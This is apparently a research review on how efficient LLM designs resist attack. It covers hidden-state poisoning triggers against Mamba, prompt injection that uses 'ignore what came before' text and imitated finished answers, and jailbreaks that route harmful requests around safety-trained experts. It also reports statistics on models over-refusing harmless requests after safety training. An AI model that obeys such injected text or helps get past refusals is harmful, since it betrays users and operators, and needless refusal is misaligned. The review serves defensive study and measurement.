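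No one appears to have directly replicated Fan and Tao's experiment, either on their models or on the much larger hybrids now in use. In the closest later comparison, Le Mercier and colleagues used an attack aimed at the fixed memory to test Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training data.

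## The view that efficient designs are easier to attack

Every saving described so far has a drawback. A fixed-state model discards the exact record of what it has read, a mixture of experts leaves most of its parameters idle for any one token, and quantization rounds the weights. The second view is that attackers can exploit these drawbacks, which would be the opposite of what Fan and Tao found. The evidence for it is strongest for purely fixed-state models and weaker for hybrids. Mixtures of experts have weaknesses too, but dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) may be no harder to attack. The damage from quantization varies so much that a buyer has to test the exact version they plan to run.

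### How a short text can erase a fixed memory

In Mamba, the input text influences how much of its old memory the model keeps. Le Mercier and colleagues call an attack on this mechanism hidden state poisoning. The attacker plants a trigger, a short run of tokens, after the information that the model will need. One token can shrink a trained model's memory by only a limited amount, but the effects of several tokens multiply.

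Suppose each token in the trigger multiplies the old memory by at most r, where r is less than 1. After L such tokens, the old content has at most r^L of its original strength. If r is 0.3 and the trigger has six tokens, that is 0.3⁶ = 0.0007, or less than a tenth of one percent. Meanwhile, the last token writes new content of some size m, which nothing in the trigger has shrunk. The new content outweighs the old once

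r^L × ‖h‖ < m, or equivalently L > log(‖h‖ / m) / log(1 / r)

where ‖h‖ is the size of the memory before the trigger. If the old memory is a hundred times as large as the last token's contribution, four tokens with r = 0.3 are enough. A transformer could still look up the earlier tokens in its cache, but Mamba cannot look back, so what the trigger erases is gone.

The derivation doesn't establish how small r gets in a real model, so the researchers used an automated search to build six-token triggers for Mamba-2.8B. With the best trigger, the memory in the model's first layer ended up almost the same whether or not the model had processed an abstract beforehand (cosine similarity 0.997, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). This confirms the arithmetic for one layer. A stronger search erased the first layer's memory even more thoroughly, but most of its triggers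 damaged the model's answers less than ordinary sentences did, so erasing that layer's memory is evidently not enough to erase the whole model's.

### The effect on a small model's answers

To measure forgetting, Le Mercier and colleagues built the RoBench-25 benchmark from the abstracts of 120 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The papers were recent enough that the models should not have seen them in training. Each prompt contains one abstract, then a trigger, six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The seven main triggers are in ordinary language, and an attacker could write them without access to the model's weights. Some imitate system messages, and others imitate the model's earlier answers.

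Without a trigger, Mamba-2.8B answered 61.5 percent of 960 questions correctly. Five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points, which could be random variation. Guessing would get half the questions right, so the model started only 11.5 points above chance, and the five effective triggers removed between 43 and 70 percent of that margin.

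Mamba might have been following an instruction to forget. To test this, the researchers compared two triggers that imitated an answer from the model. The trigger stating that the earlier text was gone for good caused a drop of 7.5 points, while the one stating that the text was safe and would be kept still caused a drop of 5.4 points. Most of the effect therefore came from the trigger's form, as one would expect if the trigger damages the model's memory rather than working as an instruction.

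Warning the model at the start of the prompt to disregard any instruction to forget did not help reliably, and it lowered accuracy even without an attack. A reminder just before the questions, naming the abstract they were about, worked better and raised average accuracy under the seven triggers from 54.5 to 58.3 percent.

None of the triggers had much effect on SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size that its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It answered every question correctly without a trigger and at least 99 percent with one. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters and seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, also stayed above 99 percent. A few attention layers therefore seem enough to protect a hybrid from the simple triggers, at least on easy questions.

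### Whether the architecture is to blame

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the architecture. Pythia-2.8B, Mamba's transformer counterpart, should have provided the cleanest comparison, but it scored only about 52 percent without a trigger. It was already guessing, so the triggers' failure to lower its score is very weak evidence that the architecture matters.

The researchers added SmolLM3 for this reason, but besides having a different architecture, it is far more capable than Mamba-2.8B and, unlike that model, has been instruction-tuned. The questions were also so easy for it that its retention of the abstract could have weakened considerably before it answered one wrong. A fairer comparison would use an equally capable, instruction-tuned Mamba, but the researchers knew of no open one of comparable size and base their claim on the mechanism instead. Jamba's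 results complicate matters further, because it consists mostly of Mamba layers and was as unaffected as SmolLM3. Among these models, instruction tuning would predict which ones resist the triggers about as well as architecture does.

The evidence on newer fixed-state designs is mixed. Mamba-2 has a single forgetting rate per head, so one token can shrink everything stored in a head, but an attacker has to affect many heads at once. The seven triggers had inconsistent effects on a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, and some even raised its score. A search guided by another language model tried 95 triggers, and 37 of them brought accuracy below 50 percent. The model's accuracy had started at only 56 percent, so even these triggers lowered it by no more than about ten points.

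Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, withstood six of the seven triggers. The seventh reduced its accuracy from 94.6 to 84.2 percent, although the same trigger had barely affected the original Mamba. Jamba's accuracy collapsed under one trigger, which an optimiser had found and which contained a special control token. But that trigger also reduced Pythia's accuracy to chance, so a fixed memory can't be the whole explanation.

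### Prompt injection against a hybrid

An attacker usually wants the model to do something, not just to forget. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore tested whether text resembling their triggers makes prompt injection more effective. They used three tasks from an existing benchmark: judging sentiment, detecting spam and spotting duplicate sentences. These tasks are similar to the company's message sorting. The table gives the injections' average success rate, in percent, for each kind of text placed before the injected instruction.

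| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 40.3 | 27.2 |
| Formatting characters | 56.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Instruction to ignore what came before | 61.2 | 49.8 | 14.2 |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 71.3 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| All three | 74.3 | 51.0 | 16.5 |

Combining all three raised the success rate against Jamba from 49.0 to 74.3 percent. The rate rose from 40.3 to 51.0 percent against the smaller Llama, a transformer, and fell from 27.2 to 16.5 percent against the larger Llama. The researchers take this as evidence that the weakness of fixed memories persists in a large, instruction-trained hybrid.

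The individual rows make this harder to accept. Imitating a finished answer, the attack closest to the triggers that worked best on Mamba, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 against both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the rise in percentage points was larger for Jamba (22 against 13). The larger Llama's rate fell under the combined attack because of the instruction to ignore earlier text, which on its own nearly halved the success rate, as Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Perhaps good training leads a model to treat such an instruction as suspicious, but that is unrelated to how the model stores earlier text.

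The three models also come from different developers with different training, and the two Llamas respond to the same text in opposite ways even though both have full attention. A much better test would run the injections on hybrid and full-attention models trained in the same way, like Moonshot's. A hybrid's fixed-state layers plausibly add risk, especially since Zeng and colleagues found that a hybrid's lookups depend on those layers, but the size of that risk is unknown without such a test. A buyer choosing between these three models can still consider that Jamba had the highest rate in every row, whatever the reason.

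### Screening for poisoned text

One defence against the attack is to check the text before the model reads it. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) presents a detector that runs a document through Mamba and examines the outputs of its layers at each token. A classifier built from decision trees then labels each token as malicious or harmless. The detector works independently of the main model, so a company could put it in front of a model of any design.

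The detector builds on the observation that Mamba's middle layers produce unusually large outputs at a trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.97 between the size of the output at layer 29 and the benchmark score, which would make output size an almost perfect measure of the damage. That figure appears to depend on a scoring error. For one trigger, the software cut off the first letter of every answer and marked them all wrong. The results table has the corrected score, but the published numbers give a correlation of about −0.97 only if that trigger still gets zero. The correlation is about −0.1 with the corrected score and −0.94 if the trigger is left out.

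This trigger produced the largest output but did almost no harm. A large output is therefore a sign that a trigger is present, which is enough for detection, but it is a poor guide to how much the model has forgotten.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with malicious triggers and one with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious items it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 95.9 percent for individual tokens and 99.3 percent for whole documents. On triggers structured differently from those in training, the score fell to 79.2 percent for tokens and 91.6 percent for documents. All 15 malicious triggers came from a fixed list, so even the harder test was static, and an attacker who could try inputs against the detector might do better.

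A high F1 score on this collection also doesn't guarantee few false alarms in use, because a third of the documents were malicious. If only one customer message in a thousand were malicious and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the rest, about five in every six alarms would be false. The company could probably accept that if a person read each flagged message, but not if the system deleted it.

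The detector needs less than 4 GB of memory and processes 1,032 tokens per second, so a 500-token message would take about half a second. A novel-length prompt of 131,072 tokens would take more than two minutes. A fixed memory saves the most on long texts, so screening at this speed could use up much of the time saved. Splitting a document across several copies of the detector would shorten the wait but need more hardware.

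### Refusals that depend on a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, whether the model refuses a harmful request may depend on which experts the router sends it to. If safety training has mainly affected some experts, an unusual wording might send the request to the others. Someone with access to the weights could also weaken the affected experts directly.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training can seem to fix this problem while leaving it in place. They gave OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, additional safety training that updated all its parameters. Its share of harmless answers under three kinds of jailbreak rose to between 99 and 100 percent. They then kept the newly trained experts but made the model use its original routing for the prompt, and the share dropped to between 54 and 61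 percent. Much of the improvement had come from sending harmful requests to different experts, while the experts that originally handled those requests could still produce harmful answers.

Their alternative, routing-aware training, first finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than plain harmful requests do. It trains only these experts, with the router frozen, and then trains the router to treat a disguised request like a plain one. After this training, restoring the original routing still left 94 to 96 percent of answers harmless. Resetting the selected experts to their old weights cut the share of harmless answers from 100 to 31 percent, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92. The selected experts were 10 to 15 percent of each layer's experts, so in this model the repair did depend on a fairly small part of the network.

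The researchers also used an adaptive attack that searched for inputs avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded in 85 percent of attempts on the original model, 60 percent after ordinary safety training and 12 percent after routing-aware training. That is encouraging, but it comes from one attack on one small model. Attacks over long conversations were harder to stop. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns still succeeded about half the time, even after a version of the training designed for long conversations.

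Training a model to resist one kind of jailbreak often did not protect it against others. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, only on jailbreaks that use persuasion, it became fully resistant to those but gave harmless answers to at most 6 percent of the other two kinds. After training on all three kinds together, it gave harmless answers to 100 percent of each. However, it also refused 24 percent of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 5 percent. Ordinary safety training led to even more of these unnecessary refusals, at 50 to 97 percent.

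Another defence uses shared experts, which many recent designs include alongside those the router chooses. A shared expert processes every token, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing the routing. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained only these experts to prefer safe answers, adding at most 0.25 percent to the number of parameters. The added parameters can be merged into the model, so they don't increase the cost of serving it. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training, in percent, with the models' average score on five capability tests.

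| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Every model loses less than one point of capability, and the improvement on plain harmful requests is large, but between a quarter and more than half of jailbreaks still succeed. Which parameters are trained seems to matter. When Meng and colleagues trained about the same number of parameters in Qwen1.5's routed experts instead, jailbreak success fell only from 66.4 to 66.0 percent.

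Qwen3.5 is also the model on which the defence could backfire. Its shared expert is small, about a tenth the width of Qwen1.5's, and most of its safety behaviour seems to be in the routed experts. When the researchers simulated an attacker who had the weights and edited the routed experts, the defended version fulfilled 13.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 5.9 percent for the undefended version. Developers who publish their weights have to worry about outsiders making such edits, unlike companies that keep the weights on their own servers.

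All four models are mixtures of experts with shared experts, but before any of this extra training, plain harmful requests succeeded between 5.8 and 61.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. The use of experts therefore doesn't determine how safe a model is. The lowest rate belonged to Qwen3.5, which is efficient in two ways because it combines experts with fixed-state layers.

### Comparisons with dense models

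A weakness in mixtures of experts supports this view only if dense models do better. In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared three pairs of small language models. In each pair, the mixture of experts used about as many parameters per token as the dense model, or fewer. They fine-tuned the models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on ANLI, a set of such problems that people wrote to fool language models.

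The mixtures of experts scored 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than the dense models on ANLI, with 50.4 percent against 48.3 percent in the first pair. The two designs were about equally safe on plain harmful instructions. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the training data helped the mixtures of experts more than the dense models.

Part of the advantage may come from the larger total size of the mixtures of experts. Chen and colleagues argue that size can't fully explain it, since the advantage on ordinary problems was smaller, at 0.2 to 1.3 points. But the dense models already got about 90 percent of the ordinary problems right and only about half of the hostile ones, so there was less room to improve on the ordinary ones. In two of the three pairs, the mixture of experts reduced errors by a larger percentage on ordinary problems than on hostile ones. In the first pair, it made 10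 percent fewer errors on ordinary problems and 4 percent fewer on ANLI.

The pairs are not exactly matched either. One of the mixtures of experts started from a trained Llama 2 model, while its dense counterpart came from a separate project. ANLI is also a static test that does not target the routing, so it would not reveal the weakness that worries Liang and colleagues.

A more theoretical result has the same gap. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) reports that small mixtures of experts lost less accuracy than dense networks when the researchers added random noise to artificial data. The models received the correct routing in advance, but an attacker would presumably try to disturb it. Random noise is also much less harmful than changes chosen to mislead the model.

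There is little reason to reject a mixture of experts for lack of robustness. Such models were as robust as dense models or slightly more so, though the comparisons used small models and weak tests. It would be sensible to ask the developer whether the model's safety training still worked when someone changed the routing, and to test the model with jailbreaks that the developer did not use in training.

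### What rounding does to refusals

The natural comparison for a quantized model is the original model. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues, was an early study of how compression affects trustworthiness. According to *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), studies of this kind found that compression can change a model's safety in ways that ordinary task scores do not reveal. *Silent Alarm* (2026) adds that compression can strengthen or weaken refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

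Later studies have found similar unevenness in newer models. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with three compressed versions: one that uses 8 bits, one that uses 4 bits with simple rounding, and one that uses AWQ, a popular method that better preserves the weights that most influence the model's outputs. All figures in the table are percentages.

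| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit | Is the simple 4-bit change larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 71.6 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 67.3 | Not with 300 questions |
| InFoBench, explicit instructions followed | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 | No |
| WildChat, ordinary requests handled well | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 | Yes, narrowly |
| SORRY-Bench, unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 | No |
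| DeceptionBench, deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 | Yes |

Quantizing the model to 4 bits with simple rounding lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.4 points and raised its deception rate by 11 points. A buyer who checked only MMLU would have underestimated the change. The 8-bit version differed less from the original, and AWQ reduced the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

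Agnihotri and colleagues used samples of 300 and gave no confidence intervals, so it is worth working out which differences could be chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n separate cases, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For deception, this gives a standard error of 4.1 points. The increase of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors, above the usual threshold of about two. The drop on WildChat is 2.1 standard errors, and the rise in unsafe requests is only 1.4. None of the 8-bit or AWQ changes in the table passes the threshold. The table contains a dozen comparisons on the last four tests, so one borderline result like WildChat's could easily be due to chance. However, every version received the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question might detect smaller changes.

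The MMLU drop may be real. It would be only 1.2 standard errors if the test had 300 questions, but the published scores are not multiples of 1/300, so the test probably had more.

A second experiment in the same study suggests that the loss of refusals is also real. On 426 unsafe requests, scored by a different judge, the 16-bit model complied with 35.9 percent and the 4-bit model with 44.1 percent, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The researchers then searched for text that would make only the 4-bit model comply, but the text they found raised its rate only to 46.2 percent. The gap between the two models widened mainly because the 16-bit model complied less often. A simple check for refusal phrases put the 4-bit model's rate at 80 percent, because many of its answers began as if complying but contained nothing harmful.

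Safety seems to have suffered much more in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but this may be mostly because the model could no longer write coherently. At 4 bits, it fulfilled 77.6 percent of unsafe requests, up from 56.7 percent, which is far beyond sampling error for 450 requests. But 42 percent of its answers were incoherent by the researchers' measure, which counts repeated phrases. The two percentages add up to almost 120, so at least 19.6 percent of all answers must have been both incoherent and, according to the judge, harmful. That overlap is almost as large as the entire increase in fulfilled requests.

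Ordinary tests would have revealed this collapse only if they required the model to write something. The smaller model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5 to 9.2 percent, while its scores on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, bias and ethics changed by less than 5 points. To score the multiple-choice tests, the researchers only compare the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, so a model that can no longer finish a sentence may still do well.

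### Four bits are not all alike

Agnihotri and colleagues studied a single family of models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models from four families, with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, another common 4-bit method. In seven of these, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although measures of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved.

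Refusal fell most in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, by 68 points, while the model's quality score rose by more than 8. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the quality measure, which compares the wording of answers with reference texts, probably missed some damage. A company that used such a measure to approve compressed models would still have approved this one.

The number of bits alone doesn't explain these losses. Kadadekar also tested models in GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. When another language model judged the answers, GGUF versions at 4 to 8 bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points. The largest change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2 bits. By the same measure, AWQ changed the rate by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51, both at 4 bits. Yet in the other study, AWQ did no clear harm to refusals in Qwen3-4B. The two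 studies may differ because of the models, how each compressed version was prepared, or both.

Kadadekar looked for a way to identify dangerous versions without a full safety test. Measurements of the models' internal workings were little help. Changes in how the models opened their refusals worked better. A score based on these changes flagged all ten versions that had lost refusals while their quality held up or nearly did. But the score's thresholds would need adjusting for other models, because Kadadekar chose them using the same 51 combinations.

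For the company with the customer messages, a drop in refusals matters mainly if the company later uses the same compressed model to write replies. These studies mostly measured refusals, honesty and bias, and do not show whether a compressed classifier is easier to mislead with a reworded message. The company could test this fairly easily by running the original and compressed models on the same hostile messages.

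Quantization can also help make a model safer. Fine-tuning a model for a particular job often weakens its refusals, even when the new training data seem harmless. *Q-realign* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts the quantization settings so that the compressed model again separates harmful from harmless requests. A company already planning to compress its fine-tuned model could restore some of the lost safety without another round of fine-tuning.

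## The view that robustness has to be paid for in compute

A third group of researchers holds that robustness requires extra computation whatever the architecture. A developer can add it once, by training the model on attacked examples, or an operator can add it to every request, by serving a larger model or letting it reason longer before it answers. The evidence is strong for training on attacked examples, mixed for longer reasoning and weak for size alone.

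### Why smooth fitting takes more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) make the theoretical case for this view in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider a model with p parameters that learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers and a label. A model with about as many parameters as examples can usually fit every label, much as n unknowns are enough to solve n equations. But the fit may be so jagged that a tiny change to the input changes the output a lot.

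The Lipschitz constant, L, measures this jaggedness. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, any model that fits its training labels more closely than the noise in them warrants must have

L ≥ c × (ε / σ) × √(nd / p)

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, ε is how far the training error lies below that noise, and c is a constant combined with some logarithmic factors. To keep L from growing with the data, p has to grow in proportion to nd. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, that would mean 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

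The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary from point to point. Its chance of fitting all n points is at most about exp(−nd / L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd / L², which rearranges into the bound.

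The theorem assumes that the parameters are limited in size and affect the output smoothly, that the labels contain noise, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in many dimensions. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry, but nobody knows how well it describes real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and proves only that L is at least of order √(n / p). This bound lacks the factor d, so it doesn't rule out a smooth fit with about as many parameters as examples.

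Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, using a guess at how many dimensions the images really vary in. The law predicted that a robust model would need one to ten million parameters, and the robust models in the experiments had between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it predicted 10 to 100 billion, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had about one billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

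### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for language models

The bound applies only to a model that fits its training data below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the bound. Large language models may never fit their data that closely in pre-training. Kimi Linear, for example, was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, far too many to memorise. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand labelled messages is closer to the case the theorem describes.

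Smoothness is also an awkward measure for text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can only be replaced by another word, which the model may represent very differently. A model could therefore be smooth in the theorem's sense and still process a message incorrectly after one word is substituted.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives only a necessary condition. A model with nd parameters can be smooth, but is not guaranteed to be. The proof also left open the link between smoothness on training data and robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since connected the two mathematically, but its result also concerns small changes to continuous inputs.

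For someone choosing an architecture, the theorem's most important limitation is that its bound applies to parameters, not computation. A mixture of experts leaves most of its parameters idle at any moment, so it could in principle meet the condition with relatively little computation. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, does not avoid the requirement, because the bound applies to the small model's own parameters.

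### Size alone in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how size and training affect the robustness of language models. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models share one design and one public training set, so differences between them come mostly from size.

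The researchers used six classification tasks and fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples for each. Two were ordinary tasks, detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. In another two, the model chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot answers. The last two were artificial, comparing two passwords or the lengths of two words. The researchers used all six tasks for Pythia and the first four for Qwen2.5. A seventh task, for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, measured whether the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused.

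Each of the three attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. One tried random strings, one used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and one built the string token by token without access to the weights. All three searched for a string separately for each input, and an attacker with more compute could run them for longer.

Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the parameter count from 124 million to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful, and on word lengths size made no visible difference. Size helped Qwen2.5 somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

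Spam detection is the task most like the company's message sorting, and clean accuracy there also barely depended on size. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98.0 percent of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest at least 99.0 percent. A company that paid for a thousand times as many parameters would have gained about one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered emails, with no assurance that the model would resist adversarial ones.

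The exception was refusal of harmful requests, where larger Qwen2.5 models consistently resisted the attack better. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already had safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. With further rounds, it fell below 5 percent for models of every size. In these tests, the added robustness required more compute, but accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

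Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute overall, because generating and training on each example takes more of it. A developer with few examples would therefore do better with a large model, unless compute is the tighter limit, in which case a small model would be better.

The protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the gradient attack also resisted the weaker attack, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. When the attacker moved the hostile string from the end of the input to a point 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning. If the company trains its model against hostile text at the end of messages, the model could still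 be vulnerable to the same attack at the start.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides increase their spending. For each model they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s

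where k is a constant for that model. If s were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of the attack. The measured slopes were all below 1. With a slope of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, doubling the defence would multiply the attacker's cost by 2^0.5, or 1.41. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then have more than they needed, and their success rate would rise above 2 percent.

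Defending can still be worthwhile when the slope is below 1. Adversarial training increases the compute needed for each attack, and the defender only has to do it once, while these attackers must use more compute for every message unless they find a string they can reuse. In the plotted example, Pythia on spam, the curves for larger models were also closer to the region where attacking takes more compute than defending. If this trend continues, defenders of very large models would eventually have the advantage, but that extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

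The absolute amounts of compute also matter. Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task that used a millionth of the model's pre-training compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with 0.001 percent of pre-training compute cut the success rate to under 10 percent. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth of pre-training compute is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about twenty seconds on an H100 running at full speed, so a determined advertiser with a copy of the weights could run such an attack.

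*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures jailbreaks by how much computation an attacker uses before half of the harmful requests succeed. Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, this amount rose twentyfold for a gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for an attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates. Both increases arise partly because a larger model takes more computation to run, for the attacker as well as the operator. The gradient attack's success rate within ten attempts fell from 99 to 73 percent, while the template attack's fell only from 99 to 94 percent. A larger model therefore gives little protection against the template attack, which most people would try first.

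More training doesn't always improve robustness either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at four successive stages of training. The template attack succeeded on every request before instruction training, on 50 percent after the first stage of instruction training, on 67 percent after a second stage that used human-style preferences, and on 90 percent after a third that used automatically checked answers. Howe and colleagues used their training compute on attacked examples, which is probably why it improved robustness so reliably.

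Neither study compares architectures. Pythia and Qwen2.5 both use full attention, so the results don't show whether a fixed-state model would need more or less adversarial training to reach the same level of robustness.

### Reasoning before answering

An operator can also use more compute when the model answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and only let the models reason for longer, which usually improves accuracy on ordinary questions too.

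In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another set, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the researchers had inserted hostile instructions. On most of these tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't work out what the attacker wants.

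The results were much less clear for harmful requests. An automated attacker that could reword a request up to 25 times kept succeeding at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information that might be used for either good or harm. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a question may not break the model's policy, so the scores partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as a failure.

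Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the benefit did not grow steadily. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which removed some of its protection.

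### Open models and a fixed reasoning budget

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, cutting a model off and asking for a final answer if it reached its budget, and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

In prompt injection tests, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, ignored an unrelated instruction planted in its data about 35 percent of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75 percent of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at hiding a secret key in its instructions from users rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed near 70 percent at every budget.

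In the injection test, the prompt included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the models more chances to find and apply that rule. Zaremba and colleagues also saw the clearest gains where the rule was explicit, so reasoning seems to help more with applying a clear rule than with judging an unclear case. The company could expect some benefit against a message containing an instruction to label it a complaint, but should expect less against an advertisement that only reads like a complaint.

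That benefit would require a lot of GPU time. QwQ-32B's weights take up 64 GB at two bytes per weight, so an H100 needs about 19 milliseconds to read them for each new token. At that rate, generating 16,000 tokens of reasoning takes about five minutes when the chip serves one request at a time, and the company only wants a one-word label. Batching would reduce the GPU time per message.

An efficient architecture could help robustness by reducing the memory needed for long reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16,000 tokens of reasoning add about 2.1 GB to the cache of each conversation, while a fixed-state model's memory would not grow. A company with a set budget could therefore run longer reasoning on more messages at once. None of these studies tested whether a fixed-state or hybrid model gains as much from the extra reasoning as a transformer does.

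### When attackers can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained malicious text, such as a secret key or steps towards carrying out a planted instruction. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to below 20 percent at 16,000.

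A simple probability argument explains the direction. Suppose each token of reasoning has the same small chance p of being malicious, whatever came before. The chance of at least one malicious token among L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With a per-token failure chance of p = 0.0001, the chance of failure is 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. Real reasoning doesn't follow the formula exactly. R1-Qwen-14B had a 10 percent failure rate at 100 tokens. With a constant p, failure at 16,000 tokens would then be practically certain, but the observed rate was lower.

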